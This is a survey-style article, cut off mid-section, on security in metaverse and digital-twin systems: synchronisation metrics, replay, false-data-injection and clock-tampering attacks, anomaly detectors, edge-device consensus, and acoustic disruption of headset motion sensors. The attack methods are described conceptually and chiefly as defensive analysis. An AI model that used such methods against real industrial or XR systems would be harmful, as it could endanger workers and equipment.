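# Security risks in metaverse applications: unreliable synchronisation, untrustworthy AI inference and data leakage

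## What metaverse applications are made of and what an attacker might want

A metaverse application is software in which people act through avatars in a shared, persistent and usually three-dimensional space, often one with links to physical things. "Persistent" means that the space continues to exist and change while a given user is offline. The novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word "metaverse" in *Snow Crash* (1992) for a parallel world that people enter with virtual reality equipment, and online games such as Second Life later offered early working versions. There is little agreement on the definition beyond these basics. *Technologies and Security Challenges in Metaverse* (Dey, Barradas and Hakak, 2026) first describes a platform that combines the physical world with a virtual one, then gives a definition in which the virtual spaces are separate from the physical world. *A Survey on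 Metaverse* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a blend of human, physical and digital worlds. The difference matters a great deal for security, because an attacker can steal, deceive or harass even in a separate virtual space, but can also break things and injure people if the space is connected to machinery.

People enter these spaces on phones and computers or with extended reality (XR), the collective name for virtual, augmented and mixed reality. *Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence-Extended Reality (AI-XR) for Metaverses* (Qayyum, Butt and colleagues, 2022) explains that virtual reality (VR) replaces the real surroundings with a computer-generated scene, augmented reality (AR) lays digital content over the real view, and mixed reality lets physical and digital objects interact in real time. An avatar is the figure that represents a user in the virtual space. With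 a headset, the user's tracked head and hand movements animate the avatar, so anyone watching it can also see how that particular person is moving.

A digital twin is a virtual model of one particular physical thing or person. Data from the original keep the model up to date, and some twins can send commands back. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found no agreed definition of this term either. The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry group, requires that the twin be "synchronized at a specified frequency and fidelity". The international standard ISO/IEC 30173, quoted in nima's *What is a digital twin?*, requires data connections that bring the two states together "at an appropriate rate of synchronisation". Both definitions include a rate of synchronisation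 but leave its value to whoever builds the system.

A 3D model of a robot arm shows the shape shared by every arm of that make, and it stays still when a real arm moves. A simulation computes how such an arm would behave under assumed conditions, and engineers may run it before anyone has built the arm. A digital twin follows one particular arm in a factory and shows where its joints are now. In *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026) use stricter terms. They call a representation a digital model when people update it by hand, a digital shadow when live sensor data flow one way into it, and a true digital twin only when data flow both ways. By that usage, a twin that only displays its object is a shadow. An attacker who falsifies a shadow can mislead the person reading it, while one who falsifies a twin that controls its object can move the object.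 Voas and colleagues see a trend towards such control and give the example of operators who command trains from an operations centre.

### What exists in 2026

Social platforms are the metaverse applications that most people know. Dey and colleagues list Roblox, Fortnite and VRChat as prototypes, and none of the three requires a headset. Meta launched Horizon Worlds in December 2021 as a social space for its own Quest headsets, but this year it shifted the platform towards phones. In February 2026 Samantha Ryan, a vice-president of Meta's Reality Labs division, announced in *Our Renewed Focus in 2026* that Meta was separating Worlds from its Quest platform and that Worlds would become "almost exclusively mobile". In *Updates to Your Meta Quest Experience in 2026*, a Meta community manager, MisterOsiris, said that Worlds would disappear from the headset's store by 31 March. In March Meta also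 decided to end headset support for Worlds altogether, then partly reversed the decision within days. According to Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*, only worlds built on the newer Horizon Engine were to lose that support. Luna also reports that by November, updates to the companion phone app had removed the Worlds feed for some users. Moving to phones reduces the movement data that a social platform receives, because a player on a phone steers with a thumb.

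Device sales follow a similar pattern. Headset shipments fell wherever a market tracker reports them separately, and glasses shipments rose, though the trackers disagree about the size of the changes. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports that second-quarter shipments fell 18% year on year for VR headsets and rose 138% for AR devices. The research firm Omdia counted 1.9 million XR headsets and glasses in the first half of 2026, down 38.7%, according to Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*. Tang's *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that 96% of the AI glasses shipped had no display. TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) gives a far lower growth rate from the research firm IDC, for a different category and period. Manufacturers are also making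 headsets and glasses harder to tell apart. In September, Meta (2026) announced VR glasses that weigh 100 grams.

An attacker cannot use glasses without a display to show the wearer a false scene. But many of these glasses have a camera and microphones, and people wear them at home and at work, so they collect much the same private material as a headset.

Industrial use has held up better than consumer VR. Counterpoint Research says demand from businesses and governments is resilient, partly because of digital twins. It also expects demand to grow for headsets used to control robots remotely or record data, especially in China. NVIDIA's Omniverse software lets engineers in different places work together on simulated factories and products. Lam and colleagues sort the uses of digital twins into thirteen domains, from mining to banking.

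### Once round the loop

For example, a technician might service a robot arm in a plant several hundred kilometres away. The technician wears a headset, stands in a virtual copy of the work area and moves the real arm by moving its digital twin. Two colleagues in other cities see the technician as an avatar beside the twin. A fitter on the plant floor wears AR glasses that overlay labels from the same twin on the real arm.

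Data in this system travel in a loop that starts with sensors. At the plant, encoders measure the angles of the arm's joints while a camera films the workbench. The technician's headset uses cameras and motion sensors to track the head and hands, and a microphone picks up speech. Some headsets also track the eyes. All of this sensing happens on the devices.

Next, AI models turn images and signals into positions, labels and words. Running a trained model on new input is called inference. Qayyum and colleagues list object detection, scene understanding, speech recognition and avatar generation among the uses of such models in a metaverse. Where a model runs depends mostly on how much delay is acceptable. Hand tracking runs on the headset because the technician would notice any lag at once. The model that locates the part in the gripper can run on an edge server, a computer in or near the plant.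 A large speech model will more likely run in the cloud, on machines in a distant data centre that another company owns. The cloud has more capacity than an edge server but adds more delay.

The results then update two records. The edge server writes the joint angles and the part's position into the twin. The platform's cloud server writes the technician's pose, and any notes the technician pins up, into the shared state. The shared state is the map and virtual objects that several users' devices read and write so that all the users see the same scene.

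The headset then renders the scene from the technician's viewpoint. Wang and colleagues give 30 frames a second as the minimum for a virtual world, which leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame. Current headsets refresh at higher rates. When the model of the plant is too detailed for the headset's processor, an edge or cloud server can render part of the picture and stream it to the headset.

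Finally, the technician moves a hand, the headset sends the new target position, the twin's software converts it into a command, and the arm's controller drives the motors. The encoders measure the new angles, and the loop begins again. The loop can also run without a person, for instance when software halts the arm because the model's output indicates a human hand near the gripper.

Standards bodies have defined formats for passing data between the physical and virtual sides in both directions. Wang and colleagues describe ISO/IEC 23005, first published in 2011, which covers converting sensor data into properties of virtual objects and virtual effects into commands for physical devices. The IEEE 2888 project, which began in 2019, has separate parts for sensors, actuators (motors and other devices that act on the physical world) and synchronising the two sides.

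Some data leaves the loop for storage. Companies improve their models with recordings of use, much of which is behavioural data, meaning data on how a user moves, looks, speaks and acts. In the example, the headset's maker stores samples of the technician's hand movements and voice in its cloud and trains tracking and speech models on them, while the plant's owner keeps the camera footage on its own server. With federated learning, the recordings instead stay on the headsets, which train the shared model locally and send only their updates to it.

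A trust boundary is a point where data pass from something that one party controls to something that another party controls. The receiver has to check the data there or take them on faith. The robot-arm system has at least these:

- between the physical surroundings and the sensors, at both ends, since a camera or microphone registers whatever light or sound reaches it;
- inside the headset, between the operating system and the apps that the technician has installed;
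- between each device and the network;
- between the plant's owner and the companies that run the edge and cloud servers;
- between the technician and every other user who can write to the shared state;
- between the twin's software and the arm's controller, the last point at which anything can stop a bad command;
- between the live system and the store of training data.

The security concerns Voas and colleagues raise about digital twins fall on the same points. Twins require many sensors on an object, gather the measurements in one place, show people a picture of the object in operation, and allow remote control. According to a summary by the news site MeriTalk, the NIST report treats these dangers as inseparable from the normal use of twins and recommends a zero-trust design, in which each component protects itself against all the others. The arm's controller would then check every command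 against safe limits of speed and reach, even those from the plant's own edge server.

### Assets and attackers

Computer security traditionally covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it, and availability means that a service is ready when people need it. Integrity means that data, computations and what users see have not been wrongly altered. This is wider than the definition Lam and colleagues use, protection against improper modification, because it includes what users see. For example, if a joint reading arrives two seconds late, its data is unaltered, but the technician who acts on it sees the arm in a position it has already left. How much delay is acceptable, and how to measure it, are questions for the study of synchronisation.

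Most assets in the example need integrity first: the arm and the people near it, the commands it receives, the state of the twin, the shared state, the outputs of the AI models, and the view in the headset. Confidentiality is the main concern for the technician's behavioural data, the camera images of a home and a factory, the design of the part on the bench, and the stored recordings and the models trained on them. Login sessions need both, because an attacker who takes over a session can look around and act in the technician's name. The stream of hand positions also needs both, because it steers the arm and may be distinctive enough to identify a person.

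A competitor might want the design of the part, an extortionist the power to stop production, and an advertiser only a profile of the technician. Dey and colleagues add stalkers and burglars, who could use a wearer's location and daily routine. They also cite a scenario from the XR Safety Initiative in which an intruder resets a headset's play boundary so that the wearer walks towards a staircase.

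What an attacker can do depends chiefly on position. The table gives the reach of each before any special defence.

| Attacker | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Another user in the same space | The avatar's movements, the technician's voice, the shared scene | Virtual objects and notes in the shared state; their own avatar, which may imitate a colleague |
| A malicious app on the headset | Whatever sensor data the operating system grants to apps, usually head and hand positions, sometimes the microphone or the shape of the room | What it draws in front of the technician; data it sends under the technician's account |
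| A network intruder | The timing and volume of traffic; its content if encryption is weak or missing | The delay and loss of messages; their content if the receiver does not authenticate them |
| Someone physically nearby | Gestures, speech and anything else in sight or earshot | The light, sound, radio signals and objects that the sensors pick up |
| A dishonest server operator | All data that the server processes unencrypted | The model, its input and its output; the state of the twin |
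| The platform itself | Nearly all behavioural data, live and stored | The headset's system software, and through it almost everything the user sees |

The more powerful an attacker's position is, the harder it is to obtain. Anyone with an account can be another user, but few people can rewrite a headset's system software. Malicious apps fall in between, and they have many opportunities because, by Ryan's figures, people spend 86% of their effective time in Meta's headsets in apps from outside developers. Good encryption keeps the content of messages from a network intruder but does not prevent delay, which may be enough to disrupt a moving arm.

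The platform doesn't fit easily in a list of attackers, because it usually has the user's formal consent to collect data, and any harm comes from later use or a breach. Server operators don't fit easily either. Most are honest, but the technician can't directly tell whether the cloud ran the promised model on the camera image or a cheaper one, and inference can be untrustworthy in other ways too. An attacker can also belong in more than one row. For example, a colleague with a grudge may be another user one day and stand beside the arm the next.

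### How the surveys sort the threats

Dey and colleagues list twenty earlier surveys of this field, beginning with a 2008 study of privacy in Second Life, and mark seven of them as concerned with security. Surveys classify the threats in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues use seven headings: authentication and access control, data management, privacy, networks, the virtual economy, governance, and physical and social effects. Dey and colleagues use three broad groups, for users, technology and governance, and note for most threats whether they endanger confidentiality, integrity or availability. Qayyum and colleagues look for machine learning weaknesses at each of seven layers of a metaverse system, from the user's experience down to the infrastructure, because earlier surveys had largely overlooked them. Lam and colleagues, who reviewed existing reviews of digital twins, identify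 seven challenges to trust, including cyber security, resilience and human error.

Such lists help an engineer who is responsible for one component and wants to know what threatens it, but they are less useful for following a single failure through the system. Lam and colleagues treat tampering with a twin's data under cyber security, the loss of synchronisation in a network outage under resilience, and desynchronisation in general under reliability, although in all three cases the technician with the headset would see a twin that no longer matches its arm. Dey and colleagues classify the jamming of radio signals under availability alone. That is right for a game, which simply stops, but when a twin freezes at its last known position and still looks normal, the jamming has damaged integrity too. Dey and colleagues also put bad data that users contribute to the joint training of a model under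 malicious virtual assets, some distance from their survey's discussion of AI.

The most important finding in this literature is Dey and colleagues' conclusion that most proposed defences are theoretical or have not been tested in real-world environments. They searched seven databases for work published between January 2008 and July 2025 and narrowed the results to 85 papers. That is a small number for a field that includes headsets, mobile networks, blockchains, digital twins and AI, and the selection excluded everything not in English. The conclusion is still plausible, because a realistic test of a defence for the robot arm would need a working plant, a live network and permission to attack both. Headset makers and plant operators also use defences that they never describe in papers, and the review cannot show how well those work.

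## Keeping a digital twin in step with its physical counterpart

Synchronisation means keeping the virtual state equal to the physical state, within a stated error and delay. The plant's owner might require the twin to show the angle of every joint of the robot arm to within half a degree and no more than 50 milliseconds late. Meeting such a requirement depends on four properties, which are easy to confuse because they usually all hold at the same time.

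A reading is fresh if the sensor took it recently, and correct if it matches the physical counterpart when someone uses it. Observers have a consistent view if they all see the same state. A reading is authentic if it came from the sensor listed as its source and nobody altered it on the way.

Suppose an encoder has slipped on its shaft and, ten milliseconds after measuring the elbow angle, sends a value that is six degrees off. The reading is fresh and authentic, and all users see the arm in the same wrong pose. Now suppose the arm has stood still since noon and the network failed at 12:05. At 1:00 p.m. the twin's data are 55 minutes old but still correct. The technician has no good reason to rely on them, though, because the twin would look the same if the arm had moved at 12:30.

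Consistency fails when a technician sees a gripper closed around a part while a colleague sees it open. Both views are plausible and may come from genuine readings taken at slightly different moments, but at most one is right. Neither user can discover the problem without asking the other.

The hardest case is a sensor that someone at the plant has tampered with. Its electronics sign the false shaft angle with the correct cryptographic key. The signature proves which device sent the message and that the message has not changed since, but not that the angle was correct when the device signed it.

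### Measuring the lag

Freshness is the easiest of the four to measure, since it needs only timestamps. The usual measure is the age of information, the time since the newest data held by the receiver was generated. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Age-of-Information and Energy Optimization in Digital Twin Edge Networks*, divide time into equal slots and update the age once per slot. If A(t) is the age in slot t, and s(t) is 1 when the device synchronises in slot t and 0 when it does not, then

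A(t) = (1 − s(t−1)) × A(t−1) + 1

Suppose the arm synchronises only in slots 3 and 5. The age starts at 1 in slot 1 by convention, then rises to 2 in slot 2 and 3 in slot 3. The update in slot 3 brings it back to 1 in slot 4. It rises to 2 in slot 5, and the update in that slot brings it back to 1 in slot 6. The average over the six slots is 10/6, or about 1.7.

Guo and colleagues also set a maximum age for every twin and prove when a network can meet it. If each server accepts one device per slot, the number of devices cannot exceed the number of servers multiplied by the maximum age. Three servers can therefore keep 60 devices within an age of 20 slots, but only if each device transmits exactly once every 20 slots. This leaves no free slot for resending a lost message, so an attacker who destroys a single message pushes some twin over its maximum age.

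Data can also become outdated after reaching the server. *MetaLore* (Ohri, Liao and colleagues, 2025) models a server that keeps sensor updates in one queue and users' requests in another. Suppose the arm's sensors send updates at 0 and 100 milliseconds, and the technician asks for the arm's position at 120. If the server has processed the second update before it answers, its data are 20 milliseconds older than the request. If that update is still in the queue, the gap is 120 milliseconds, even though the network delivered everything promptly. Giving more computing power to sensor updates narrows the gap but makes users wait longer, so *MetaLore* trains a learning algorithm to adjust the split. An attacker could presumably widen the gap by flooding the server with requests, without tampering with the sensors.

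Old data put an object in the wrong place only if it is moving. If the tip of the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and the twin's data are 200 milliseconds old, the headset draws the tip 10 centimetres from its true place. At 20 milliseconds, the error is one centimetre. Stopping the arm at the right point is harder still because the command also takes time to travel. With a delay of 200 milliseconds in each direction, the tip moves 20 centimetres between passing a mark and receiving a stop command, even if the technician reacts instantly. *Digital Twin Networks for 6G Wireless Systems* (Oikonomidis, Michailidis and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of actuation delay among the unsolved problems of twins that control physical objects.

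Age of information exaggerates how out of date a twin is when the object mostly stands still. The age of incorrect information is the time since the twin last matched the object, so it stays at zero for as long as they agree. Because this measure also has a limitation, Cosandal and Ulukus (2026) propose a third, the age of staleness, in *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State*. It is the time since the object was last in the state that the twin now shows.

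An example adapted from theirs shows the difference. A gripper starts open, half closes at second 2 and closes fully at second 4. A sensor samples it at seconds 0 and 3, and a slow network delivers the samples at seconds 1 and 5.

| | Just before second 5 | Just after second 5 | At second 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Position the twin shows | Open | Half closed | Half closed |
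| Age of information | 5 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| Age of incorrect information | 3 s | 3 s | 4 s |
| Age of staleness | 3 s | 1 s | 2 s |

The update at second 5 replaces a wrong position with a more recent but still wrong one. This lowers the age of staleness from 3 seconds to 1. It does not reduce the age of incorrect information, which might grow indefinitely if the gripper kept moving faster than the network could follow.

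Cosandal and Ulukus derive a formula for the mean age of staleness when the object jumps at random between a fixed number of states. With eleven states, one change a second on average, and transmissions that take a tenth of a second on average, the mean age of information is 200 milliseconds, while the mean age of staleness is about 26 milliseconds because the twin is right about 83% of the time. Computing either of the newer measures requires the object's true state, so an engineer can use them to design or test a system, but a twin that has lost contact with the object cannot compute them.

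*Bidirectional Age of Incorrect Information* (Schiavo, Favero and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to pairs like the technician and the arm, where each side needs information about the other. In its model, each party measures its own state from time to time and sends some of the results to the other. The technician's count returns to zero only when the headset has the hand's correct position, the arm's sensors have the arm's correct position, and the arm's position has reached the technician.

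If the hand and the arm both move, the ordinary age of incorrect information returns to zero when the headset measures the hand again, but the bidirectional age keeps rising until the arm has measured its joints and sent the result. The technician's count can be zero while the arm still works from an old hand position, so a designer of a remote-control system has to check both parties' counts.

If each party measures itself m times a second and transmits a fraction p of the measurements, Schiavo and colleagues find a mean lag of (2p + 1) / (4pm) seconds. With ten measurements a second, the mean is 75 milliseconds when each party sends every measurement and 300 milliseconds when it sends a tenth of them. The formula does not include how often the states change. The result is meant to be a long-run average, but the calculation starts at the first error and leaves out the periods when everything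 is right, so it better describes the lag during an error. Schiavo and colleagues also assume that both parties are honest and leave untrusted ones to future work.

### How an attacker separates the two

The simplest attack is to delay messages and then deliver them unaltered, so that every signature is valid and every value was correct when sent. A receiver can defend against this by rejecting data older than a set limit, provided the timestamps are trustworthy.

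In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine messages and sends them again later. Replaying fifteen minutes in which the arm was idle would show the technician a motionless arm while the real one swings across the bench. A counter or timestamp inside the signed message lets the receiver recognise the repeat, but not if the attacker replays the signal to the sensor itself, before anything signs it. A replay is also more convincing if the recording comes from a time with similar activity. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026), a study of street counters that feed a city's digital twin, tests replays of counts from exactly a day or a week before, when the streets were probably about as busy.

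False data injection means replacing measurements with invented ones. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish a scaling attack, which multiplies every reading by a constant, from a ramp, which adds an error that grows too slowly for any single step to look odd. The most dangerous form is a coordinated injection, in which the attacker alters the readings of several sensors so that they all fit the same false state. On the robot arm, this would mean changing both the joint angles and the camera's estimate of the gripper to match a pose that the arm could take but is not in.

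Clock tampering corrupts the timestamps that the other defences depend on. Setting a sensor's clock ahead makes old readings look new, while setting it back makes the receiver discard good readings as too old, so the twin freezes. If the attacker shifts only one joint's clock, the twin combines angles from different moments into a pose that the arm may never have held.

A rogue twin is a counterfeit that passes for the genuine digital twin. A technician who connects to a rogue twin of a robotic arm works on an arm that doesn't exist, while a controller that accepts the rogue twin's commands moves a physical arm. To prevent this, the twin and whoever or whatever connects to it must authenticate each other, but designers sometimes forget to make the twin prove its identity to the user.

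Every plant loses some messages, so an ordinary network fault is not necessarily a security failure. If the twin greys out the arm and the controller halts it, the owner loses only some production. As with jamming, the fault becomes a security failure if the twin freezes but still looks normal, or if the controller executes commands based on the old state. This is true whether an intruder or a forklift truck cut the cable. A fault that an outsider can trigger at will is also a security failure, even if the arm halts safely each time. In all these cases the immediate response can be to stop the arm. The cause matters afterwards because an intruder will try again, while an accidental break will probably not recur once the cable is repaired.

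### Replicating state over a hostile network

In *A Digital Twin Based Industrial Automation and Control System Security Architecture*, Gehrmann and Gunnarsson (2020) use digital twins to protect factory machines. Anyone outside the plant must interact with a machine's twin in the cloud rather than connect to the machine itself. The only traffic into the factory network is the synchronisation between the two.

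They set seven requirements for this to work. Synchronisation must be secure, and fast enough not to delay time-critical control. The twin must authenticate every external connection and check what each requester is allowed to do. The machine's software must stay trustworthy and be recoverable after an attack. The factory network must block all traffic except protected synchronisation, and the twin must withstand attempts to overwhelm it with traffic.

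One definition of secure synchronisation has three requirements. Twins that start in matching states and receive no input must continue to match. An eavesdropper must learn nothing about the machine's state from the messages. It must also be impossible to substitute a message that both sides accept but that leaves them in different states.

The replication itself takes four steps in each cycle:

1. The machine computes a provisional new state from its current state and its own inputs.
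2. The twin does the same with its current state and the requests from outside.
3. The twin sends its changes to the machine, which merges the two provisional states into a final one.
4. The machine sends its changes back, and the twin adopts the matching state.

Conflicts cannot arise in the merge because each side writes only to its own part of the state. On the robot arm, the machine would write the joint angles and the twin would write the target position, and each would copy the other's values without changing them. A third part, perhaps the motor temperatures, could stay private to the machine. The pause between steps 2 and 3 is valuable for security because a separate program can inspect the twin's provisional state and abort the cycle before the arm has received anything, for example if the new target lies outside the work area.

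Gehrmann and Gunnarsson prove that the two states stay consistent and that the scheme's other security properties follow from the encrypted channel, provided that the channel keeps messages secret and rejects altered or repeated ones. They tested the scheme on a small industrial controller, a Raspberry Pi 2 computer, while it installed a software update. Each synchronisation used about 0.38 milliseconds of processor time and sent 22 bytes in each direction. The update became noticeably slower only at 100 synchronisations a second, a rate that also raised traffic to the controller from about 1 to 11 kilobytes a second. This answers earlier researchers' concern that continuous replication would use too much bandwidth, at least for simple machines. However, the replicated state contained only a few fields about software versions, and a moving arm with a camera would have to send far more data.

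Gehrmann and Gunnarsson's proofs rest on the strong assumptions that nobody attacks the machine or the factory network, that all inputs to the machine are trustworthy, that both sides have a secure clock, and that a message arrives in every cycle. The model therefore doesn't cover a tampered encoder. Its false angle would enter the machine's part of the state, and the scheme would encrypt it, protect it from alteration and copy it exactly to the twin. Assuming a message in every cycle is also a problem if the two sides save bandwidth by sending nothing when the state is unchanged. The receiver then cannot tell silence from a cut cable unless it also expects a regular heartbeat message.

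### Noticing that the twin has drifted

If the channel cannot guarantee that the sensor is trustworthy, another option is to check whether its readings are plausible. *Digital Twin Degradation* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) does this with a neural network that learns how a plant normally behaves. The network reads the last 50 time steps of sensor values and control settings and predicts the sensor values 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead. Subtracting each prediction from the measurement gives a residual, the part of the measurement that normal behaviour does not explain.

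The method next condenses the residuals into a handful of features, such as their size and how fast they grow from the 1-step to the 10-step prediction. A statistical model trained on normal operation gives each set of features a score, which is higher the less probable the features are. A single high score means little, since sensors are noisy. The alarm therefore uses a cumulative sum, a running total that adds each standardised score minus a small allowance of 0.05 and never falls below zero. It sounds when the total passes 3. (A mirror-image total watches for scores that stay unusually low.)

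With scores of 0.4, −0.6, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3, the total is 0.35, 0, 1.15, 2.20 and then 3.45, which sets off the alarm. A single score of 2.5 between ordinary ones would not have set it off.

Kampourakis and colleagues trained the method on normal data only and tested it on three public datasets: SWaT (from a water treatment testbed), HAI (from an industrial control testbed) and BATADAL (from a simulated water supply network). They ran each test twice, once with clean data and once with the twin's input delayed by 10 steps and partly missing. They also used the fixed delay as a proxy for clock drift.

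| Dataset | Twin's input | Attacks caught | Mean time to alarm | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Clean | 35 of 35 | 22 steps | 1.38% |
| SWaT | Degraded | 35 of 35 | 26 steps | 1.65% |
| HAI | Clean | 48 of 50 | 28 steps | 0.48% |
| HAI | Degraded | 49 of 50 | 44 steps | 1.67% |
| BATADAL | Clean | 2 of 5 | 10 steps | 0.50% |
| BATADAL | Degraded | 4 of 5 | 12 steps | 1.67% |

The paper's headline figure is "up to 98% detection reliability" on SWaT, with false alarms below 2%. The 98% is the share of attacks caught, which was 100%, multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate.

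After each alarm the detector holds the alarm for 10 steps and then stays quiet for 50, so it can start at most one alarm every 60 steps, a rate of 1.67%. The false-alarm rate is exactly this in two of the three degraded tests and very close to it in the third, on SWaT. If the rate counts alarms started per time step, as Kampourakis and colleagues define it, the degraded detector was going off in normal operation about as often as its settings allowed. An alarm that went off every 60 steps regardless of the data would also catch every attack longer than 60 steps. The increase from two to four attacks caught on BATADAL may therefore just reflect more frequent alarms, although Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that degradation can make attacks more visible. The clean results on HAI are more persuasive because the detector caught 48 of 50 attacks with roughly one false alarm every 200 steps.

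The method also doesn't distinguish an attack from a benign fault, as Kampourakis and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on attacks lasting longer than network trouble, but a worn encoder also produces a lasting discrepancy. The detector's location matters too, because the experiments delayed the twin's input but compared its predictions with undelayed measurements, which exist only at the plant. A detector in the cloud, behind the same slow link as the twin, wouldn't have them.

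Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues add a physical law to the learned model. Their twin estimates how many people walk along each street in central Melbourne from 58 counters, which cover only 1.18% of the walkable segments. The number of people entering a street junction must equal the number leaving, apart from those who enter or leave a building, station or car park there. The detector scores each hour on how far the counts differ from the prediction and how badly the estimated flows break this rule. An attacker can learn to imitate usual patterns, but the false counts must also be consistent with this rule to keep the score low.

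They measured the benefit against a simulated attacker who knew everything about the detector and searched for the most damaging changes it would miss. With one compromised counter, the attacker could misplace 9.4% of the city's pedestrian traffic without the rule and 4.3% with it, a reduction of 54%. With 20 compromised counters, a third of the total, the attacker could misplace 62.8% without the rule, and the rule reduced this by only 19%. When they replaced the street map with a network that only linked nearby places, most of the benefit disappeared, which is good evidence that it came from the physical law. The numbers depend on one search algorithm, and a cleverer attacker might do more damage.

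Slow attacks remained difficult to detect. For a ramp that grew over 30 days, the best detector took a median of 79 hours to respond and failed to detect 26% of cases within a week. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues also ran the system on data from the pandemic, when the streets emptied but nobody had tampered with the counters. It flagged 42% of the hours in the first month and adapted after 19 days, whereas a fixed threshold flagged 83% and never adapted. So this detector cannot distinguish an attack from an unusual but genuine event either.

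Physics constrains a robot arm more tightly than a crowd. The arm's links do not stretch, and its motors must draw a current that fits the load and the acceleration. A detector could test these relations many times a second instead of once an hour, so the approach might well work better for the arm, but the Melbourne results do not measure how much better.

### Agreement among edge devices

Another approach is to have several computers check one another. *Consistent Physical-to-Virtual Mapping in Digital Twins* (Cao, 2025), a doctoral thesis, describes PolyTwin, which uses clusters of edge devices to turn camera images into digital twins. In each cluster, one device works out where a person is, another what the person looks like, and another what the person is doing. One of these devices combines the results into a proposed update, signs it and sends it to the others.

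The Proof-of-Consistency protocol then has each of the other devices process the same camera data with the models it did not run the first time. A device votes for the update if its results agree with it within a tolerance. Once two-thirds of the cluster have voted for the update, the devices record it on a blockchain, a ledger that they keep jointly and that none of them can alter alone.

Cao assumes that fewer than a third of the devices are malicious, so a cluster needs at least four devices to tolerate one. But the proposer does not vote, and an update in a cluster of four needs three votes, so all three of the other devices must approve it. This makes a false update hard to pass, but it also lets one device block all the others' updates by keeping silent.

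In Cao's tests, the vote took a median of about 0.57 seconds and the final agreement on the ledger about 12 seconds. The tip of the robot arm travels 28 centimetres in 0.57 seconds, and Cao's target for visual updates that feel instantaneous is 50 milliseconds, so the protocol is too slow to approve each of the arm's movements. It suits slower events better, such as a trade in Cao's PolyExchange prototype, where cameras recognise that two people have exchanged an object by hand and the system then records a matching transfer on the blockchain.

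The thesis also deals with users who see different states. The companies that host the virtual world arrange all its objects in a tree of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The root hash changes if any object changes, and the companies agree on it through their own blockchain. A user who doubts what one company shows can ask for the few hashes that connect the object to the root, recompute the root and compare it with the agreed one. The technician and the colleague could settle their disagreement about the gripper this way. To save time, though, a company may show a new state before the companies agree on its root, so someone may act on that state before it can be checked.

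The devices in a cluster agree on how to interpret the camera data. If an attacker feeds the camera an old recording, every honest device will find the same person in the same place, and the vote will be unanimous. The vote can also miss honest mistakes. PolyExchange recognised 93% of trading gestures in simple scenes, and if the devices run copies of one model, they will tend to misread the remaining gestures in the same way. The vote does expose a device that reports a false result, which is useful when different companies own the devices, but it requires the other devices to run the models too. Checking a remote model without repeating its work requires other techniques.

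To detect a false feed, the cluster would need evidence from a source other than the first camera. It could use a second camera at another angle, or compare the image with readings from the joint encoders and motor currents. An attacker would then have to falsify several different kinds of sensor data at once and keep them consistent. In Melbourne, that was a serious obstacle for someone with one counter, but much less so for someone with twenty.

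## When headsets and shared maps misrepresent the surroundings

A headset draws everything relative to its own estimated position, so an error in that estimate shifts everything it draws. A technician may then reach for the wrong place even if the digital twin matches its robot arm to the millimetre. A map shared by several devices can also put a label on the wrong machine. Even when every position is correct, an app can draw an object that people mistake for a real one. An attacker needs very different access to cause each of these problems.

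### How a headset finds its place

A headset measures its own motion with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains accelerometers to measure changes in speed and gyroscopes to measure turning. Starting from a known position, software adds up the readings many times a second to work out how far the headset has moved, so errors in the readings add up too. A constant error of a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds. An error of 0.1 metres per second squared, about a hundredth of gravity, therefore puts the headset's estimated position off by 5 centimetres after one second and 5 metres after ten.

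Cameras limit this drift. The software picks out distinctive points in the images, such as the corner of a workbench, builds a map of them, and calculates where the headset must be to see them from that angle. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM.

Headsets track handheld controllers in a similar way. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *False Reality*, describe the PICO 4 Pro, a VR headset whose controller tracking takes 500 IMU readings a second but only 30 camera measurements. Between camera measurements, the estimate rests on the IMU alone. When a measurement does arrive, a standard method called a Kalman filter corrects the prediction:

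new estimate = prediction + K × (camera measurement − prediction)

In this simple form, K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the filter relies on the camera. If the prediction is off by 10 centimetres, the correction removes 8 centimetres of the error when K is 0.8, but only 1 centimetre when K has dropped to 0.1.

The shared state also depends on matching camera images. *That Doesn't Go There* (Slocum, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the shared state as a store that devices write to and read from. To write a hologram (a virtual object placed in the real world), a device uploads camera images of the place and the hologram's position. Some services also require IMU readings or GPS coordinates. To read the hologram, another device uploads its own images of the place. If enough points in the two sets of images match, the server returns the position and the device draws the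 hologram there.

This is how the fitter's AR glasses could find the labels on the robot arm. The glasses use images to look up data in the store, and a photograph of the arm may work as well as the arm itself.

### Disturbing the sensors

The accelerometer in a headset has a tiny weight on springs. Sound at the right pitch makes the weight resonate, so the accelerometer registers movement that has not happened. Earlier researchers had crashed drones with sound. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Siren Song*, tried the same principle on a HoloLens 2, Microsoft's mixed-reality headset. They put the headset on a remote-controlled toy car, with a loudspeaker 5 to 10 centimetres away, and drove the car forward for ten seconds while playing a tone.

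In more than 90% of runs, the headset reset its position to the starting point, probably because the IMU readings no longer agreed with the camera images. Virtual objects that should have stayed put in the room jumped forward by the distance the car had travelled. Huang and colleagues call this "snapback".

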